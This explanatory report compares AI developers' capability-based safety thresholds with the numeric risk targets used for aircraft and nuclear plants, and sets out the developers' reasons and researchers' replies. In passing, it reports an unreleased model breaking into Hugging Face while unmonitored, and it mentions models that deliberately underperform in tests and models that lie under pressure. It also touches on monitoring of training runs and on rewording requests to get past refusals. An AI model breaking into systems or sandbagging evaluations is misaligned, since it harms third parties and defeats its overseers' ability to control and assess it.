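# Why AI developers use capability triggers instead of numeric risk targets, and how risk researchers reply

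## What capability triggers and risk targets are

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many publish a safety framework, a policy on the severe risks their models might pose, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most of the twelve include a threshold, a point fixed in advance at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop.

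AI developers mostly define these thresholds by what a model can do. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators work to stated maximum probabilities of serious harm. Some risk management researchers want AI developers to adopt such maximums too, and developers have given reasons for not doing so, or not yet.

### Risk, hazard and capability

In its technical sense, risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then licensed the country's nuclear plants, defined it as "the chance and the consequences taken together" in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992). HSE also insisted on specifying the event that the probability refers to, which everyday talk leaves out. A "1 in 1,000 risk" means little unless we know what the harm is, who faces it and over what period.

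A hazard is something that could cause harm, and the risk is the chance that it does. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, treats this distinction as fundamental in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024). Radioactive material, for example, is a hazard even in a sealed store. A dangerous ability in an AI model is closer to a hazard than to a risk. A model that can explain how to make a deadly pathogen could cause harm, but the size of the risk also depends on who can use the model, what they want, how well the safeguards work and what other obstacles those users face.

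### The two kinds of threshold

A capability trigger is a described ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt once a model has it. Developers usually call it a "capability threshold". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens (*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

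A risk target is a stated maximum for the probability of a harm of a given size. The literature also uses "risk threshold" and "risk tolerance". To take made-up figures, a developer might require that the chance of its model enabling an attack with 1,000 or more deaths stay at or below 1 in 500 a year:

P(an attack with at least 1,000 deaths in a year) ≤ 1/500

The statement needs all its parts: a size of harm, a period and a ceiling.

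In practice, capability triggers and risk targets require developers to make different comparisons. With a trigger, a developer compares test results with a described ability. Evaluators might ask the model biology questions, or have volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with and without the model's help. A trial with volunteers measures uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with a stated baseline. The evaluators then judge whether the results show that the model has the described ability.

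With a risk target, the developer compares an estimated probability with a ceiling. Nuclear operators do this routinely. In its safety report for the UK EPR, a reactor design, EDF Energy assesses the risk to a member of the public from radiation in accidents and compares the result with the regulator's numerical targets. Analysts have to work through the sequences of events that could end in a radioactive release, because no single test can measure such a probability.

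For AI, the corresponding tool is a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a model's abilities could lead to harm, with a probability at each step where possible. Suppose (again with invented figures) that 20 people a year try to use a model for an attack on the scale just described, that 1 in 10 of them gets past the safeguards, and that 1 in 200 of those who get past then succeeds because of the model's help. Multiplying gives

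20 × 1/10 × 1/200 = 1/100

successful attacks a year. At values this low, the expected number of attacks is almost the same as the probability of at least one, so the model misses the 1-in-500 target by a factor of five. Now suppose the developer improves its safeguards until only 1 person in 100 gets past them. The result falls to 1 in 1,000, well within the target. The model's ability is the same in both calculations, and a capability trigger that it crossed in one it would also cross in the other. The Frontier Model Forum concedes as much when it warns that capability thresholds alone may miss how people could use a system after its release.

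A risk estimate is a judgement of how likely a harm is and how large it would be. The difficulty is in obtaining the inputs. Where data are scarce, analysts use expert elicitation, a structured method for obtaining probabilities from specialists. A risk estimate can be as simple as "low", but it must be numerical to be compared with a numerical ceiling.

A developer also has to decide whether to estimate absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total risk of a harm from all sources. Marginal risk is the part that one model adds to what already exists, including other available models. If an equally capable model is already free to download, the marginal risk of releasing another might be close to zero while the absolute risk remains high. The worked example estimates marginal risk, since it counts only attacks that succeed because of one model's help.

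The Frontier Model Forum also describes compute and outcome-based thresholds. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, and the Forum considers it at best a first filter for deciding which models need a closer look. An outcome-based threshold starts from a set of intolerable outcomes and the scenarios that could produce them, and the developer then tests whether its model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios. The Forum says capability thresholds have become the most common type in safety frameworks.

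A capability trigger sets the point at which a developer must do more. Deciding whether the resulting safeguards are sufficient is a separate judgement, which can also be made without numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes that Anthropic's policy required protections against misuse to be robust to "persistent attempts" but set no measurable performance criterion. One way to organise the judgement is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Someone must still decide what level of safety is acceptable. The nuclear industry has long used safety cases, and a British site licence requires an adequate one, as ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026, consultation draft) explains.

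### Risk targets for aircraft and nuclear plants

For catastrophic failures of the systems on large aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses a ceiling of one in a billion per flight hour. Its guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), ties the permitted probability to the severity of the failure:

| Severity of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) |
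|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion |

An analyst calculates the average by predicting how many times a failure will occur over the whole life of every aircraft of a type and dividing by the total hours those aircraft will fly. If a fleet flies 100 million hours in total, a failure whose rate is exactly at the catastrophic ceiling would be expected 0.1 times, so most probably it never happens.

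The ceiling applies to each failure condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces it to an objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all systems together, divided among an assumed 100 failure conditions. The accepted chance of a crash from system failures is therefore a hundred times higher than the "one in a billion" that some people quote, and it doesn't include pilot error or weather.

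The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, and it treats meeting the numerical guidelines as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. It does not consider it feasible at present to quantify the probability of crew or maintenance errors, and it excludes sabotage from the external events that an analysis covers.

British practice for nuclear plants uses two risk figures. HSE set a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year as the most that any member of the public should bear from any large industrial plant, and likened it to the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident. It likened the lower figure, 1 in 1,000,000 a year, to the risk of being electrocuted at home. It considered this risk broadly acceptable and thought it would not be reasonable to look for further improvements that cost money, as long as precautions were maintained. Between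 the two figures, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, weighing the benefit of each further reduction against its cost. For new nuclear power stations, HSE also adopted a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 a year.

Only the 1 in 10,000 figure is a limit, though people often call both figures limits. An operator whose plant poses a risk of 1 in 500,000 has not breached a limit, but it must keep asking what more it could reasonably do to reduce the risk.

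Both figures also describe one person's chance of dying, not the chance of a disaster. HSE treated disasters separately, as "societal risk". It suggested that the most society would tolerate for a major event was 1 in 1,000 a year, and that the aim should be less than 1 in 5,000. It based this on a rough comparison with the Thames flood barrier and a cluster of hazardous plants at Canvey Island. ONR also has a risk target for accidents that could eventually kill 100 people or more. AI safety frameworks deal mainly with large-scale harm, so the 1 in 10,000 figure doesn't carry over directly, and a target for AI would probably look more like these societal figures.

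ONR does not apply its numerical framework to security, because an "intelligent adversary" acts in a deliberate, planned way that does not lend itself to numerical estimation. This is another limit on the comparison, and it matters more for AI than for reactors because much of the harm that AI developers worry about would come from such adversaries. The aviation and nuclear figures are therefore good examples of risk targets, but weaker evidence that a target would work for deliberate misuse.

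### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the governments of the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea announced a voluntary agreement by sixteen companies to set thresholds for their most capable models. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. The UK government had added more organisations to the list by February 2025. The document archive AGORA reproduces the full agreement as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

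Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France was to host in early 2025. The framework would set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The company would explain how it had chosen those thresholds, give examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk, and take input from trusted actors, including its home government where appropriate. It would then monitor how close its models came to the thresholds. The companies also agreed to continue developing and deploying a model only if they judged that the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, would stay below the thresholds. The UK government's press release highlighted the extreme case, in which the companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the thresholds.

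The Seoul commitments let a company define its threshold by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards in place, deployment context, other relevant risk factors, or some mixture of these. The only formal requirement is that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached the threshold. A developer that publishes capability triggers without probabilities therefore keeps its Seoul commitment on this point.

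A filter that blocks dangerous answers lowers the risk but leaves the underlying ability in the model, so a model that has crossed a capability trigger normally stays across it, however good the filter is. A developer that wants to deploy the model anyway and call the residual risk tolerable must judge that risk against something other than the trigger.

The governments did not separate the two ideas either. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations at the same summit agreed to develop shared "risk thresholds", including an agreement on when model capabilities could pose severe risks. The phrase "risk threshold" in an official document may therefore not refer to a probability.

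### Numbers that are not risk targets

A safety framework can include numbers without setting a numeric risk target. For example, a developer might decide that a model has a dangerous ability once it correctly answers 80% of the questions in a virology test. This pass mark makes the capability trigger more precise, but it doesn't specify how likely harm is or how bad it would be.

A developer might also define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 1,000 people. This number sets a threshold for severity but no limit on probability. The FAA's guidance sets both. It classes a failure as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, and caps the probability of such a failure at one in a billion per flight hour.

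A developer that publishes an estimate of the yearly chance of a catastrophe, such as 1 in 2,000, has not set a risk target unless it also states the highest chance it will accept. Without that limit, outsiders cannot tell whether an estimate of 1 in 300 would have made the developer stop.

A single policy can contain both capability triggers and a risk target. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) favours basing different types of threshold on different measures, including model capabilities and estimates of the probability and severity of harm. The dispute is over whether a developer with capability triggers should also say how much risk it accepts, and what role that figure should play. Developers could base a decision on the figure alone, as the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation does when it holds a licensee responsible for a nuclear site until the most exposed person's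 risk of death from the remaining radioactivity is below one in a million a year. They could treat it as one piece of evidence alongside engineering judgement, as in aircraft certification. Or they could use it earlier, when deciding which capabilities should count as triggers.

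## What developers say in their policies and reports

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members in mid-2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made the case for capability triggers in two documents that year. In the February brief, the Forum treats the choice of threshold as a trade-off between relevance and ease of measurement. Developers can easily count the computation used to train a model, but the count is a poor guide to danger because newer algorithms get more ability out of less computation and some large models have only harmless abilities. The probability and size of a harm would be the most relevant thing to measure and the hardest. Capabilities fall in between, and the Forum calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise".

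The Forum accepts that risk targets work in aviation. Regulators there can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable record, their models may fail in new ways, and the harm depends partly on how people and institutions react, which is hard to model. The Forum therefore calls risk thresholds "currently challenging to implement", but adds that they could offer a more direct basis for decisions if robust methods of estimating risk became available.

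In the meantime, the Forum argues, developers can use capability thresholds while risk estimates are still uncertain. Suppose one team at a company puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000. If the company set a ceiling of 1 in 1,000, the teams would disagree about whether the risk exceeded it. But after watching a trial, they might still agree that the model can guide a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure.

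The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) lists five ways in which AI differs from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One is "nascent risk quantification". Nuclear engineers can often start from the failure rates of components. If a type of pump has failed 12 times in 60,000 hours of operation (invented figures), they can use a rate of one failure per 5,000 hours. Nobody has a similar record of mass-casualty attacks that succeeded because of AI. The Forum says that estimates of AI risk are therefore more qualitative, and that developers' numbers often come from consulting experts.

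The other four differences also make estimation harder, though the Forum presents them as difficulties for risk analysis in general. A frontier model is a general-purpose technology, so its developer has to anticipate a much wider range of harms than a reactor operator does, and any total would leave out harms nobody thought of. Many abilities are both useful and dangerous. For example, the biology that speeds up drug discovery can also help someone make a weapon. Developers also have to plan for models that don't exist yet. Finally, much of the danger comes from adversaries, who can change their plans when a safeguard stops them. ONR keeps security out of its numerical framework for a similar reason.

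Some of these difficulties also affect capability triggers. A developer that fails to imagine a harm won't test for the ability behind it. But once a developer has chosen an ability, it can run the same test on each new model and see how the results change, which it can't do with the probability of an attack that has never happened.

### A risk judgement without a number

The Forum describes two thresholds that developers apply in sequence. The first is a capability trigger, called an "enabling capability threshold", which marks an ability that could enable extreme harm if the developer released the model without further safeguards. Once a model crosses it, the developer applies an "acceptable training or deployment threshold" to decide whether the model, together with its safeguards, is safe enough to release or train further.

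The second decision can't rest on capability alone, because safeguards reduce the risk without removing the capability. According to the Forum, developers decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable by combining capability test results, the expected effectiveness of the safeguards, and society's resilience. These are all inputs to a risk estimate. In the worked example above, the share of attackers who got past the safeguards determined whether the developer met its target.

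The developers describe the second threshold in words, whereas a risk target would give a probability. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether its own "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether its own "effectively reduce potential harms".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the company reaches such a judgement. Staff first identify the ways the severe harm could occur in the planned deployment. For each one, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and how effective it must be. They report the results with an assessment of the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, then considers the model's abilities, the threat, the safeguards and how much risk other companies' models already pose. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards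 insufficient. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee. Google DeepMind also sends its response plans to internal councils for approval, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025).

OpenAI could set a numeric standard for an individual safeguard, such as requiring a filter to block 99% of the dangerous requests in a test. But the company doesn't describe how to combine such figures into a probability of severe harm or say what probability would be too high.

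OpenAI comes closer to estimating risk in a newer document, its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian and EU rules. OpenAI says there that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. It makes these estimates "where appropriate and practicable" with risk tiers, which describe a model's abilities. For example, a model reaches the second cyber tier if it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-protected targets. A model's tier therefore indicates roughly what the model can do, but not how likely OpenAI thinks an attack is.

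OpenAI also says that it applies "safety margins" when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In engineering, a safety margin is usually a measured gap, such as the difference between the load a beam will carry and the load that would break it. OpenAI's example is instead a cautious rule for handling doubt, under which it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what might invalidate that reasoning. However, its sections on assessing and accepting risk give no maximum probability. If OpenAI already estimates probabilities internally, an inability to estimate them cannot fully explain why it sets no maximum, although the estimates could be too rough to hold a company to.

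### Triggers and numbers in seven policies

The table compares seven developers' policies. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are based on the Forum's June 2025 account. The entries for xAI and Magic come from xAI's 2025 policy and Magic's 2024 policy.

| Developer | What triggers action | Numbers and points of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Defines severe harm in deaths, injuries and dollars; compares a model's help to novices in biology and chemistry with the tools of 2021 |
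| Google DeepMind | An ability at a "Critical Capability Level" | May relax security if other widely available models have similar abilities and have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks |
| Meta | An ability essential to a threat scenario, followed by a rating of the risk as moderate, high or critical | Looks for outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, could not produce |
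| Microsoft | A described capability threshold | Looks for uplift beyond current tools and information, including open-weights models |
| Amazon | A "Critical Capability Threshold" | Looks for material uplift beyond public research and existing tools |
| xAI | Answers to restricted questions; dishonest answers | Fewer than 1 in 20; fewer than 1 in 2 |
| Magic | Skill at programming | 50% on a coding benchmark |

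Meta's policy comes closest to rating risk directly, though its ratings are words rather than numbers. The company first asks whether the model has an ability essential to a threat scenario, such as "PhD level proficiency in biology" for a biological weapon. It then rates how much the model could help bring about the catastrophe in the planned deployment, so the same model could receive different ratings depending on whether people use it through the company's own interface or download it for free.

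Google DeepMind (2025) moved in a similar direction that September, when it added a trigger for harmful manipulation that refers to "expected harm at severe scale". In probability theory, expected harm is the sum of the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Anyone applying that phrase strictly would have to estimate a risk before deciding whether the model had crossed the trigger, but Google DeepMind attached no figure to the phrase.

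xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put numbers into its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. It said it would deploy a system only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It set a second pass mark on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure, where the rate of dishonest answers had to stay below 1 in 2.

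These pass marks measure how a model behaves in a test, so outsiders can tell fairly easily what would count as a failure. They can't tell how much risk a pass leaves. Suppose that every rewording of a forbidden question has an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer. Someone who tries once will probably fail, but someone who tries 20 rewordings will get at least one answer with a probability of

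1 − (19/20)²⁰ ≈ 64%

The risk also depends on how many people try and whether the answer helps them, so a model that meets the 1-in-20 standard could be safe in one deployment and dangerous in another.

Magic, a start-up that develops AI for programming, used a benchmark as an early alarm in its 2024 policy. If a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, Magic would put in place a full programme of dangerous-capability tests before much further development or a public release. The score is weak evidence of whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, but it gave a small company a simple rule for when to start testing for those capabilities.

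OpenAI's definitions of severe harm and catastrophic risk give numbers for the size of the harm but no maximum probability. The *Preparedness Framework* defines a harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of 2023 used the same financial figure but referred only to "many individuals" killed or severely harmed. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers much smaller disasters, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI explains that its own framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law.

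OpenAI also puts a number on one of its capability triggers. A model reaches the Critical level of self-improvement if, among other possibilities, it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI may have been able to set such an exact trigger because a company can track the speed of its research in its own records. For biology, it uses the less exact test of whether a model gives "meaningful" help to a novice.

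Among these developers, OpenAI gives the clearest reason for building its policy around capabilities. It wants thresholds "we can measure", and it tracks a category of risk most closely only if it can find tests of abilities that closely follow the potential for severe harm. There must also be a plausible path to the harm, which must be severe, not already possible with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

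Requiring abilities to be measurable lowers the priority of some risks that are hard to measure. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower-priority research list in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons without access to classified information. The list also includes models that deliberately underperform in tests. Being hard to measure doesn't make these risks smaller, and OpenAI says it will keep investing in ways to study them.

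In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The 2025 framework called for OpenAI to halt further development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

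Events in the months before that announcement give some evidence of how such a policy works in practice. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training and now required close monitoring of its most capable training runs, which took about 20% more computation. OpenAI acted after finding that Astra might be at the Critical level, and after an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. So a capability finding can lead a developer to accept delays and extra computation. But OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do, and a capability trigger does not protect people if the developer misjudges the capability. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework.

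### Karnofsky's case for if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky made a more general argument for capability triggers in 2024, when he was at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He had helped develop the idea the year before and had encouraged companies to adopt it. He later joined Anthropic.

Karnofsky calls these policies if-then commitments. Under such a commitment, a model with a certain ability must have certain safeguards in place, and the developer will delay the model if they aren't ready. His main example is a model that could advise an amateur on building a chemical or biological weapon. The developer would promise to deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and to store it where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it.

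One attraction of the promise is that people can agree to it while disagreeing about the future. Those who think such a model is imminent expect the promise to bring strong safeguards soon, while those who think it is far off, or will never come, expect the promise to require little more than some testing. A risk target would be harder for the two groups to share in practice, because even if they agreed on the maximum level of risk, they would disagree about whether a developer was above it.

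Karnofsky also thinks the commitments give people something definite to work towards. Test designers know which ability they are looking for. A company that expects its models to have the ability in two years knows when its security must be ready, and can hire accordingly. Companies might then compete on safeguards, because a developer without them could not release its best models.

Karnofsky acknowledges that testing is hard. Researchers can't run the ideal experiment, which would give determined amateurs a model and basic equipment and see whether they could make and release a weapon. They could instead have volunteers work on a harmless pathogen that presents similar difficulties. They could also have a human expert play the part of the AI and advise volunteers by text message, to learn where advice helps most. The simplest tests ask the model questions about biology or chemistry, and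 in 2024 these were the most common. A poor score on an easy test is good evidence that a model lacks the dangerous ability. A high score is much less informative, so Karnofsky suggests that developers act while the ability still seems some way off.

In a second paper, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed five criteria for choosing the ability, which he calls a tripwire:

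- A plausible account connects the ability to a threat to society.
- Reducing the risk to a low level could require difficult safeguards. If cheap measures are enough, developers can simply adopt them.
- Without those safeguards, the threat could do very great damage.
- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that developers could in principle run and base key decisions on. Such a test may be difficult and expensive, so developers would also design cheaper, more practical ones around it.
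- The ability might emerge relatively soon.

A limit eval might require a model to guide an amateur through a safe task as hard as producing a weapon of mass destruction. A model that passed might still be unable to cause a catastrophe, but nobody would have a practical way to check. Karnofsky argues that the developer should therefore act on the strong possibility that the model could cause one.

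For the third criterion, Karnofsky looked for threats with a "nontrivial likelihood" of more than $100 billion in damage, or a "substantial likelihood" of more than $10 billion. These thresholds are almost risk targets, but they give the probability in words instead of numbers. His underlying principle is that safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying a model's benefits. To apply that principle exactly, a developer would need the kind of estimate that the Forum considers hard to produce.

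Karnofsky acknowledged that the companies had published their tripwires with little explanation of how they chose them, and he hoped that deeper public analysis would follow. He expected judgement calls about likelihood and risk tolerance to remain important even then. He argued against waiting for the analysis because it could take years, and AI developers are building more capable models in the meantime. This is a good argument for starting with capability triggers, but it doesn't justify stopping there once developers have better estimates.

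### Competitors and the public

Competition comes up in the developers' documents as part of a technical question about what a developer should compare its model's risk with. The Forum describes two answers. A developer can fix a standard at a certain date, such as 2023, and never adjust it, or it can assess marginal risk against a baseline that moves as other models appear.

The Forum sees problems with both fixed standards and marginal assessments. A fixed standard is clear and consistent, but it could hold back a careful developer if its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards, and the Forum doubts that developers could sustain it without industry-wide standards. Marginal assessments can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep". If ten companies each add a risk that looks negligible beside what is already available, the total may be substantial. An irresponsible developer can also raise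 the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model.

Several companies make their promises depend on what others do. Google warns in its policy, as quoted by the Forum, that the "social value" of some safeguards is "significantly reduced if not broadly applied". Before it changed its policy in 2026, Anthropic first assessed a model against a fixed 2023 baseline, but it could reconsider its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. OpenAI allows itself to lower its requirements if it can confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must then announce the change, stay more protective than that developer, and judge, without a numeric threshold, that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

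In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article in the Greek technology press. Each time a model was about to pass a limit, its developer would have to show adequate safeguards. OpenAI argued that common standards would let companies keep building more capable models without putting the more careful companies at a disadvantage. It had paused its own training, which hurt its competitive position, without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

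Even this proposal relies on capability triggers. OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains models make by reasoning step by step. Perplexity is also less directly related to any particular harm than a test of biological knowledge is, so OpenAI would be giving up some of what the Forum calls relevance to get a number.

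This explains why a developer might refuse to hold itself to a fixed level of risk while its rivals do not. It is a weaker reason for not publishing a number, because a developer could publish a limit on marginal risk, or one that applies only if competitors accept it too.

The developers also say that the choice of an acceptable risk isn't theirs alone. In February 2025 the Forum wrote that setting risk thresholds would require difficult discussions about values, involving people from across the AI industry and beyond the developers. In June it went further, saying that the final decision about acceptable trade-offs requires inclusive public debate and suitable institutions. OpenAI said in September 2026 that whether to pursue AI that improves itself without human involvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI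 risks, urges to set global rules* (2026). According to InfoCom, OpenAI also holds that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

This reason would apply even if scientists could estimate the risk perfectly. If they knew it was 1 in 5,000 a year, someone would still have to decide whether that was acceptable. Until the public debate has taken place, developers make that decision themselves whenever they release a model near one of their thresholds.

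### OpenAI on safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) recommends that developers prepare structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

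The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) explains that OpenAI's guidelines cover training models to behave as intended, containing them and monitoring them, but not deploying them. One recommendation is an alert system that automatically pauses a training run when the model takes a dangerous action. A developer can adopt measures like this without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

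Time might solve the problem of missing data that the Forum describes, but complexity could be a lasting problem. If each new generation of models behaves in new ways, the evidence that developers collect on one generation may not apply to the next. OpenAI made the remark about complexity when discussing safety cases and did not offer it as a reason for having no risk target. It would count against risk targets too, since a developer would normally use a safety case to argue that it had met one.

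### Who gave each reason

Concern about legal liability is a motive that others attribute to developers. A company might well worry that a court would treat a published risk estimate as an admission that it knew of the danger. Neither of the Forum's documents mentions this, and OpenAI doesn't give it as a reason for relying on capability triggers.

| Reason | Who gave it, and where | Status |
|---|---|---|
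| Methods for estimating AI risk are immature | Frontier Model Forum, February 2025; Frontier Model Forum, June 2025 | Stated by the industry body, as a reason why risk targets are hard to implement now |
| AI safety cases can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power | OpenAI, September 2026 | Stated by a developer, but about safety cases; applying it to risk targets is an inference |
| Capabilities are easier to test | Frontier Model Forum, February 2025; OpenAI, April 2025 | Stated by the industry body and by a developer |
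| People can agree on a trigger while disagreeing about the likelihood of harm | Karnofsky at the Carnegie Endowment, September 2024 | Stated by an outside advocate who later joined a developer |
| Competitors may not accept the same limits | Frontier Model Forum, June 2025, which also quotes Google's policy; OpenAI, April 2025 | Stated by developers, as a reason to adjust safeguards or avoid a fixed standard; using it to explain the missing number is an inference |
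| Society has not agreed how much harm is acceptable | Frontier Model Forum, February 2025; Frontier Model Forum, June 2025 | Stated by the industry body; OpenAI has said similar things about self-improving AI and superintelligence |
| A published number could increase legal liability | Not in the Forum's two documents or among OpenAI's stated reasons | Attributed to developers by others |

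## What risk management researchers propose

The main advocates of risk targets for AI agree with the Frontier Model Forum that nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably. They disagree with developers and with one another about what a company should do until the estimates improve. Some want the company to write down a maximum level of risk and use it mainly to choose better capability triggers. Others want the maximum to be binding, so that the company must pause development if its safeguards can't keep the risk below it.

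### The case for writing down a number

SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management, argues that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it sets a capability trigger, even if it never estimates the level. Its blog post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* illustrates this with a typical conversation about one of Anthropic's safety levels, each of which pairs a degree of dangerous ability with a set of safeguards. One person thinks the safeguards are too weak because of a scenario that could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of that scenario at about 5% and, when pressed, calls that acceptable because reducing it much further would be hard and inaction seems at least as risky.

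The two of them agree about what the model can do but disagree about how likely the disaster is and how much risk is worth taking. No test of the model's abilities could settle how much risk is worth taking. Karnofsky saw it as a strength of capability triggers that people could agree on one while disagreeing about the likelihood of harm. SaferAI sees this as a weakness, because the disagreement comes back when someone has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Both have a point, because agreeing on a trigger helps a company adopt a policy but doesn't determine when it can release a model that has crossed the trigger.

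In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, give five arguments for risk targets. Their main argument is that a risk target refers directly to the harm that people outside the company might suffer. A capability is only a proxy for that harm, and a developer may pick one that turns out to be harmless. The Forum agrees on this point.

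A target also lets a company compare different dangers in the same units, such as deaths or dollars. Suppose a company's biology trigger corresponds to a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of a thousand deaths, and its cyber trigger to a 1 in 100 risk of the same number (both figures are invented). The company would let the cyber risk grow a hundred times larger than the biological one before it acted, and nobody could tell this from the wording of the triggers. Koessler and colleagues admit that a company could find the mismatch by estimating the risks, without setting a maximum acceptable risk.

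A company can ignore its own risk estimate, but this is harder when the estimate exceeds a maximum the company has already announced. Setting the maximum in advance also guards against motivated reasoning, since a company with a finished model to sell has a strong incentive to decide that the risk is acceptable. The drawback is that a company that can't change the maximum may be tempted to lower its estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to divide up the work. For example, a company could ask separate specialists about acquiring a biological agent, producing it in quantity and releasing it, instead of asking each one about the risk of an attack as a whole.

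Finally, the researchers argue that if a regulator sets a maximum risk, it doesn't have to prescribe particular safeguards, which might soon be out of date, and companies can look for cheaper or better ones. But the regulator then needs enough expertise to check each company's estimates, and may have to produce its own.

Koessler and colleagues also reply to the objection that developers of a general-purpose technology can't foresee all its effects. They accept the concern but would limit the risk target to certain effects rather than drop it. They think the case for a target is strongest where a single event causes large-scale harm and there is no downstream company the law could hold responsible instead.

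### Advice that concedes much to developers

Koessler and colleagues cautiously recommend that companies define risk targets, use them to help set capability triggers, and then rely mainly on the triggers when deciding whether to train or release a model.

To set a capability trigger from a risk target, a company would build risk models and find the level of capability at which risk would exceed the target unless it added safeguards. Nobody can map every route to harm from a general-purpose technology, so the company could start with a few important scenarios. The US nuclear regulator set a precedent by using its safety goals to judge whether plants in general need new requirements.

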